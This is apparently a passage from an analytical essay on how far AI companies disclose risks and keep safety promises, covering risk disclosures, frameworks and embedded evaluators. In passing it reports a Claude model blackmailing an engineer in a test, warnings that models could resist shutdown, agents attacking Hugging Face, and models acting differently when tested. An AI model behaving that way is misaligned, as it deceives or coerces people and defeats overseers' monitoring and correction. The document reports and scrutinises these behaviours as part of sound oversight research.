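The delay between knowledge and admission depends on the starting date. Teague wrote his survey in 1953, and in 1999, 46 years later, Philip Morris acknowledged an overwhelming scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer. The delay was still 35 years if counted from the US Surgeon General's 1964 report, which removed any reasonable doubt. Exxon's staff described the mechanism of global warming in 1979, and ExxonMobil called the risk "widely recognized" in a 2002 advertorial, 23 years later and seven years after the IPCC's 1995 report. Facebook kept quiet about Cambridge Analytica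 for a little over two years. The delays may have shortened because leaks spread faster, but older cases have also had more time to come to light, and the sample excludes any company still concealing something from 2010.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Unlike the tobacco companies, AI developers publish a good deal of evidence against their own products. No cigarette company announced in 1954 that its own tests had produced tumours, whereas Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario. Executives at AI companies also warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe.

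ExxonMobil is a closer and less reassuring precedent for AI companies. It too published its research and had experts on the leading scientific panels, and it still misled people who read only its advertorials. A fair test for an AI developer is therefore whether its advertising, sales material and lobbying agree with its technical reports. A company that describes a model's deceptive behaviour in a long system card and then tells customers the model is safe would be repeating ExxonMobil's pattern on a smaller scale.

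A company's warnings about future AI are also weak evidence that it is honest about present harm. An executive who thinks a later model could threaten humanity has no commercial reason to deny it, since nobody can sue over a model that does not exist. The same executive has a strong reason to play down evidence that a chatbot is harming teenagers now, and families have already begun suing AI companies over chatbots. Social media companies are the better comparison for present harm. The word "risk" deserves the same attention here as in ExxonMobil's advertorials or Facebook's warnings to investors. It is accurate for an AI system that might one day escape control, but misleading for harm the company has already recorded.

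Outsiders can't check AI companies' claims as easily as they could check those of tobacco and oil companies. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950 by interviewing British hospital patients, without the industry's help, and climate scientists could measure the temperature themselves. Nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model without the company's permission. An independent evaluator who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to publish a harsh report, even if nobody has threatened to withdraw access. Social media companies can also restrict outside research. In 2021 Facebook, citing users' privacy, disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising.

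AI companies also pay for much of the research on AI safety, through their own laboratories and through grants and computing credits. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who compared large technology firms with the tobacco industry in 2021, argued that such funding helps companies influence academic work. The comparison is incomplete, because much of the safety research that AI companies fund is meant to find dangers in their own products. But the tobacco committee also employed able scientists and funded respectable work, which did harm by drawing attention away from the main question. To judge a grant, an outsider needs to know who chose the question, whether the funder can stop publication, and whether the researcher could find other money after an unwelcome result.

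The method is hard to apply to claims about whether advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Supran and Oreskes could use the IPCC's reports to decide when doubt about climate change stopped being reasonable, and historians of tobacco have the Surgeon General's report. No comparable body has reached a settled conclusion about AI, so researchers cannot currently say whether an executive who calls the danger speculative is manufacturing doubt, or whether one who calls it grave is telling the truth. Internal documents could still show whether either executive says something different in private. For narrower claims, such as whether a company ran a promised test or knew about a fault before release, the method works as well as it did for Cambridge Analytica.

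The history also comes from a biased sample, because the documents come mainly from companies that were sued, investigated or exposed by insiders. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies have misled the public about a danger, and lawyers who suspect wrongdoing sue 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the 80 honest companies. Then 10 of the 14 companies that have to open their files, or 71%, will have misled the public. Someone who reads only the court records would greatly overestimate how common deception is. Plaintiffs' lawyers also choose the worst messages from millions of pages.

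The record is also biased in the other direction, because companies withhold some of the most revealing papers. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* notes that tobacco companies still withhold certain documents as privileged or as trade secrets, even though court settlements require them to publish most of what they produced in litigation. Companies may also avoid creating a record. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold certain communications in which its lawyers appeared to have advised researchers to limit or block findings about teenagers. Companies that know about the Exxon memos or the Haugen leak may decide to do less research, which would reduce their legal risk but leave them less informed.

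Outsiders have so far seen only a small part of what AI companies write internally, so the absence of an AI equivalent of the "Doubt is our product" memo is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is hiding something serious, and that if it were, there would be a 10% chance that a document proving it would have surfaced by now. By Bayes's rule, the fact that nothing has surfaced should lower the reader's estimate only to about 47%. If the developer had handed over its files during years of litigation, so that the chance of such a document surfacing was 80%, its absence would lower the estimate to about 17%.

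## Text analyses of what companies say about AI risk

Outsiders have seen few internal papers from AI companies, but the companies have published thousands of pages. Researchers analyze these by collecting a set of documents, deciding what counts as a mention of a risk, and counting the mentions. An omission is more significant where the company had a duty to disclose the risk, and that duty is much stronger in a filing for investors than in a blog post.

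### Which risks large companies acknowledge

The broadest of these studies is by Saeri and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT FutureTech, a research group. They selected the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 at random from the next 900. They gathered 539 documents, including sustainability reports, AI policies and an annual report from every company. A language model flagged passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and a human reviewer then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

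By this lenient standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk at all. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62% (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). Some of these companies may have little AI risk to acknowledge. Apart from a handful of service companies, miners, builders and most kinds of manufacturer mentioned the fewest risks, and AI is a small part of what many of them do.

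Comparing the companies with experts the researchers had surveyed about the same risks is more revealing. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions specific to AI. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The table gives seven of the 24 risks. Its third column covers the 13 companies among the largest 100 that develop general-purpose AI.

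| Risk | Largest 100 companies that acknowledged it | General-purpose AI developers that acknowledged it | Experts' estimate of severe or catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 85% | 39% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 15% | 69% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 62% | 50% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception | 4% | 31% | 54% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 15% | 39% |
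| Racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the experts considered more severe. Across all the rated risks, the rank correlation between severity and acknowledgement was -0.16, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

The gap between discrimination and misalignment is especially hard to justify. The experts thought the two were about equally likely to cause severe harm, and held general-purpose developers slightly more responsible for misalignment (4.9 on a scale of 1 to 5, against 4.6). The gap more likely exists because discrimination is a familiar legal problem, with statutes, regulators and past lawsuits, so companies already have departments that know how to write about it.

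The 15% figure represents only two companies out of 13, and a third would have raised it to 23%. The 13 include Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but also the chip maker AMD and the telephone company China Mobile. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are missing because they were not listed on a stock exchange. The researchers also left out system cards and similar documents because these describe single models rather than a company's governance. Developers are most likely to report tests for misalignment there, so the figure does not mean that only 15% of frontier developers admit the problem. It does show that someone who reads a typical developer's corporate reports will probably not learn of the problem, much as ExxonMobil's newspaper readers were unlikely to learn of its climate research.

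Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the companies in the sample also fund the research group. Saeri and colleagues state that no funder influenced the data or the analysis, and they have published both the data and the code. Large companies had little to gain from these results, so the funding is not a strong reason to doubt them. The coders' judgement is a bigger source of error. When two people independently decided whether a passage acknowledged any risk, their agreement beyond chance was between 0.43 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Differences of a few percentage points between risks therefore mean little, but the gap between 85% and 15% is too wide to be explained by coding.

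### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The report's "Risk Factors" section must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, and nearly all of the increase came after 2022. In the 2024 filings, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, and 7% mentioned it in the description but not as a risk.

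The 43% includes companies that warned only that a competitor might use AI better. To find out what the warnings were about, two of the researchers classified 444 sentences from the 2024 filings of 50 companies: the ten largest American technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competition, five on harms to society such as fraud or bias, and two on reputation. None of the companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, job losses or AI's effect on the environment.

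The omission of environmental harm probably reflects the type of document more than the companies' views. In the later MIT study, which included sustainability reports, 54% of the general-purpose developers acknowledged environmental harm. Companies readily told investors that they might lose the AI race, but none of the 100 largest acknowledged in the documents collected that the race might make AI less safe.

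Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also noticed that the big technology companies tended to attribute harm to others, such as criminals who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data, and seldom mentioned their own part in building the system. Meta warned that it "may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties". Benoit would call this shifting the blame if it came after an accusation. When the companies did mention flaws in their own technology, they usually used general or hypothetical terms.

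This finding is plausible but weakly supported. The researchers studied only ten technology companies and did not count how often the companies blamed others or wrote in hypotheticals. The companies are also sometimes right to blame others, because criminals do misuse AI. A stricter study would record, for every sentence, who was supposed to cause the harm and whether it had already happened. The second check would catch warnings that present past harms as hypothetical, which the SEC accused Facebook of giving its investors.

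### Why the channel matters

A company that leaves a significant risk out of its 10-K can face action by the SEC and, in serious cases, criminal charges against its executives. Shareholders can sue too, but since a 2024 US Supreme Court ruling, the main anti-fraud rule lets them sue over a half-truth but not over complete silence. A false statement in a blog post can also bring penalties, but a company can usually leave a risk out of one legally, unless California's Senate Bill 53 requires the disclosure.

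However, companies must tell investors only about what could hurt the business, so a harm that falls entirely on other people belongs in the filing only if it might lead to a lawsuit, new regulation or lost sales. A 10-K that doesn't mention unemployment is therefore poor evidence that the company expects none.

Liability also encourages companies to list too many risks. An extra warning takes little effort to write and helps the company's defence if the harm occurs, because investors can't easily claim they weren't warned. A mention in a filing is therefore weak evidence that managers are worried, though leaving out a danger they knew to be significant would be a serious matter.

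Unlisted developers avoid these duties until they want to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which companies file before a public offering, and the full text became public in October. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages for them, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail.

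Anthropic's filing partly departs from the pattern in the earlier 10-Ks because it includes harm that has already happened and involved the company's own models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a passage about a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in an attempt to break into about 30 targets in 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. The warning about blackmail is consistent with test results the company published in May 2025, so on this point it has told investors much the same as it told researchers.

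The filing is better evidence that Anthropic is not hiding a danger it knows about than that its managers really expect a catastrophe. Leaving out a known danger is legally much riskier in a prospectus than in an essay, but exaggerating one is only slightly riskier, since shareholders will not sue because a catastrophe failed to happen. The website The State of AI was therefore only half right when it argued before the filing that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until the company had to put it in a legal document. The same 93 pages also cover chip supplies and the loss of key staff, so their length is weak evidence of how much weight the managers give to extinction. The warnings may even help to sell the shares, because the founders' letter to investors presents Anthropic as a company created largely to avoid AI's dangers.

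### OpenAI's vocabulary and the charge of ethics-washing

Critics who think a company's concern is mainly for show often accuse it of "washing", a term taken from greenwashing, which means making misleading environmental claims. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) describes "ethics/trustwashing" as promoting responsible AI without the governance or controls to support it. An example is a company that publishes an ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits behind it. Safety-washing is the same practice with the language of safety. To support either charge, a critic must show both that the company made the claim and that its practice did not match.

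Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) analyzed OpenAI's public language in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They collected 424 website articles and 30 publications, dated December 2015 to July 2025, and used software to count how often 75 concepts appeared, grouping related forms such as "safe" and "safety". The table shows the counts for the website articles in selected years.

| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July | All years since 2015 |
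|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 | 1,688 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 | 886 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 | 167 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 16 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles contained any form of the word "ethics". The article that used it most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. The researchers' own reading of the articles implies at least 21 uses, so the software seems to have missed a few, but "safety" was still far more common. Academic publications used "ethics" more often. Of the 180 that the researchers screened, 31 contained it, and the 30 in their final collection were chosen because they did.

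The growth in these figures is hard to interpret because the researchers did not adjust for how much OpenAI published each year, and a company that publishes more will use most words more often. This does not affect the finding that "ethics" is rare relative to "safety", since both counts come from the same articles. Wilfley and colleagues also conclude that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary", but their table does not support this, because the count for "ethics" was zero from 2015 to 2018 and highest in 2024.

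Words also change their meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule a trained program uses to choose its actions, but by 2023 it often referred to governance. Some uses of "safety" in 2019 refer to Safety Gym, a piece of OpenAI software. An article about racial bias in a chatbot may discuss an ethical problem at length without using the word "ethics", so counting the word underestimates attention to the subject.

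The counts don't establish the "significant ethics washing" that the researchers say they found. A company that rarely mentions ethics can hardly be using the word as a cover. If OpenAI is using any word that way, it is most likely "safety". To show that, the researchers would have had to compare what OpenAI wrote about safety with what it did, such as whether it ran the tests it described. They recommend such a comparison for future research.

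OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text. This is the paper's best evidence of empty labelling, but it is ambiguous because many of the articles may have been about safety.

The study does support the more modest claim that OpenAI presents the problems of AI mainly as matters of safety and risk. Wilfley and colleagues argue that this framing favours technical and compliance staff over social scientists and the people whom AI affects, and that it draws attention away from questions of justice. The articles cannot show whether OpenAI chose the framing for that purpose.

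### Emphasis, omission and what lies behind them

Text analysis is good at measuring emphasis and at finding omissions that nobody would notice in a single document. One annual report that left out the danger of racing would not seem odd, but it is striking that none of the 100 largest companies mentioned it in theirs.

Text analysis can't establish what a company knew. A risk may be missing from a published text because nobody at the company thought of it or because lawyers deleted the paragraph about it, and only internal documents or witnesses can show which. Nor does the number of times a company mentions a risk show that it is sincere, because repeating a word commits the company to nothing.

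Companies' statements about AI risk also don't show how the companies act. Of the 100 largest companies in the MIT study, 71 described at least one precaution, but they rarely gave enough detail to connect it to a particular risk. Only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described precautions without acknowledging any risk. Companies that expect analysts to count their mentions of risk could also improve their scores by adding a few sentences and changing nothing else.

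Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a short common list of AI risks, plus others that depend on their industry and their role in developing or using AI. Companies would also name the precaution that addresses each risk. A fixed list would make it more informative when a company omits a risk, and naming the precautions would give outsiders specific claims to check.

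## Checks on whether AI companies keep their safety promises

Outsiders can check more about a promise than about a mention of risk. Researchers have scored many AI companies against the same list of promises, and the results show which companies publish evidence that they kept them. The scores rarely show why a company kept, changed or dropped a promise, so finding out means following the promise from the day the company made it.

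### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and to protect the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

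Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave each company a point for every indicator its documents showed it had met.

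The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that they found it had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may protect its weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Meta, which scored zero, was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, although the commitment still applied to its unreleased models. Apple had signed only five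 months before the cut-off date.

High scores need similar caution. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published about themselves and ignored leaks and press reports. This is fair in that every company controls its own score, but a company that overstates its efforts would also score well. A company earns the same point for "Advance AI safety research" whether it employs ten safety researchers or a thousand. We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. OpenAI had hired outsiders to red-team GPT-4 before it signed, so it would have earned some of its points anyway.

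### What safety frameworks commit companies to

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks. The non-profit SaferAI assessed them in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

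A company that matched the highest score among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54% overall, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

| Part of the framework | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and how the company monitors them | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
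| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

A company could object that aviation has had decades to develop its practices, and that SaferAI's staff helped write the standard behind the criteria. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because it includes only practices that at least one competitor had already committed to. The widest gap is in governance, where companies could appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

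Most of the frameworks say the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. A company that has only promised to consider a pause can carry on without breaking its promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Vague wording also reduces a company's legal risk now that California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks.

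Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their safety frameworks without clearly justifying it. A reader who sees only the current version would not notice the change. The researchers acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what the company does. They scored whether a commitment was present, and two careful readers might score the same sentence differently.

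The non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies from A to F on their conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba a D or D−. No company scored above a D on preparing for existential risk. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so its choice of questions is not neutral, but its ranking broadly agrees with SaferAI's.

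Some of the index's evidence comes from the companies themselves. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and with private evaluators. It said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide when to report them.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

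In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI systems much more intelligent than people under control. It said that over four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem. This promise looks specific because it includes a percentage, a purpose and a time frame.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for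 computing power. These people were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but their account agrees with what Leike wrote under his own name.

Sam Altman replied at the time that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That August he said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This changed both the amount of computing power promised and its purpose. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and went on to use 1,000 over the four years, the original promise was 20 units for superalignment, while the later one, read literally, was at least 200 units for safety of any kind. The larger total could include routine work such as filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT, and none of it would have to go to superalignment.

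OpenAI's announcement did not say how it would count the 20% or when it would report its progress. Although the promise gave a specific percentage, outsiders could not check it without OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI could have kept the 2024 version of the promise without anyone outside knowing, but the available evidence suggests it did not deliver what the superalignment team had been led to expect.

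### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

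Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace. It had also hoped its policy would encourage governments to act, but they had moved slowly. The argument about a pause may well be right, but Anthropic could have used it in 2023, when it made the promise and already had well-funded competitors that had promised nothing similar. The changes by 2026 were that governments had done little and a pause was no longer a remote possibility.

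The new condition would fail if other companies copied it. If three equally advanced developers would each pause only with a clear lead, none would pause, however dangerous their models became. Stelling and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry. Their 34% figure for Anthropic applies to the earlier policy.

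Anthropic announced the change openly, and anyone can compare the two versions. That was more honest than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it. But Anthropic did worse on reliability, which is also part of deserving trust. A public commitment constrains a company only if breaking it does the company serious harm, and the embarrassment evidently wasn't enough to stop Anthropic. Readers have reason to discount any company's promise to stop at some future point, at least until the company has accepted a loss in order to stop.

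### Promises to publish safety reports

The White House commitments included public reporting on new models, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments also promised transparency. In spring 2025, several of them released important models without the usual report.

In late March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. It published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. This is a poor reason, because the public was already using the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them.

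OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said that none was coming because it was not a frontier model. That excuse may fit the letter of the July 2023 commitments, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, covered only models more powerful overall than anything the industry had already released. A company could therefore release a long series of slightly weaker models, used by millions of people, without having to publish a report on any of them.

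xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said soon after the release that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but readers could not see the results. Of the three companies, xAI gave the public the least to go on, since an assurance that tests took place says nothing about what they found.

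OpenAI's recent practice is better. In August 2026 it published a safety report even for an update to GPT-5.6, saying the new models had not reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It also explained that it ran safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and capability tests at the highest, to find an upper limit. The report included, for the first time, tests of how the models treat teenagers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* refers to system cards for the later GPT-6.2. By then California law required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so this improvement may owe more to the law than to the earlier promises.

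### Anthropic's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them the kind of access its own employees have. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Outside testing used to be more limited, and until recently evaluators often received a finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims about its models or add evidence for them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models miss some of the worst dangers. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and the risk depends partly on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring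 covers every use of the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the argument. The Hugging Face attack does support the argument, though, because testing a finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier.

Anthropic made its pledge after some resistance. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates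 frontier models and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture details. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined kinds of redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover.

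These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge, but they see less than METR does.

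Anthropic has therefore carried out the central part of its pledge with one evaluator, about five weeks after making it. It compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and to leave things unread. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

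The comparison with banks has another flaw: banks do not choose their inspectors, but Anthropic and OpenAI do. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, yet it lists as an evaluator Accenture, a consulting firm that partners commercially with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. METR has no comparable interest. If Anthropic published a harsh METR report alongside its own, that would be better evidence of independence than any contract.

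### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI moved more slowly. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company had published seven principles for outside assessors. One would give OpenAI time to fix problems before findings are published. A short delay is normal in computer security, where early publication can help attackers, but it also gives a company time to prepare its answer.

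OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR to the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough |
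| Team and duration | Six people, continuing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Interviews | Staff encouraged to talk as they would to colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
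| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR has a narrower job at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and examine monitoring records and intermediate versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. The two have also preliminarily agreed to an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not agreed on the assessment's scope.

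Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for those researchers, although it will publish some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire's task has little to do with checking OpenAI's claims for the public.

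### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Critics say these terms fall well short of employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She complained that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor who can speak only to people on an approved list is unlikely to learn about a problem that no one on the list wants to mention.

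Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves individual members of the assessors' teams and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, and some of its objections are stronger than others. Any company would screen assessors who will handle its most valuable secrets, and Transluce says OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Control over whom the assessors may interview is harder to justify on those grounds.

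Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, so he may be resentful, but his description fits the terms the assessors published. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, even though Transluce had every reason to present the project favourably. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. He also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

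OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and ask OpenAI to confirm what they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive source code, training data and technical documentation.

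The reply is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't answer the charge about the pledge. Altman had said how much access evaluators would get, and Anthropic had given METR roughly that much a month earlier, despite the lack of an industry standard. However, Altman set no deadline, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. By November 2026, OpenAI had started bringing in evaluators but had not given any of them the access it promised.

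Although the assessors' access is limited, they are allowed to describe the restrictions in their reports, so readers can treat a refusal as evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to its work. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report that it declined. Transluce will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

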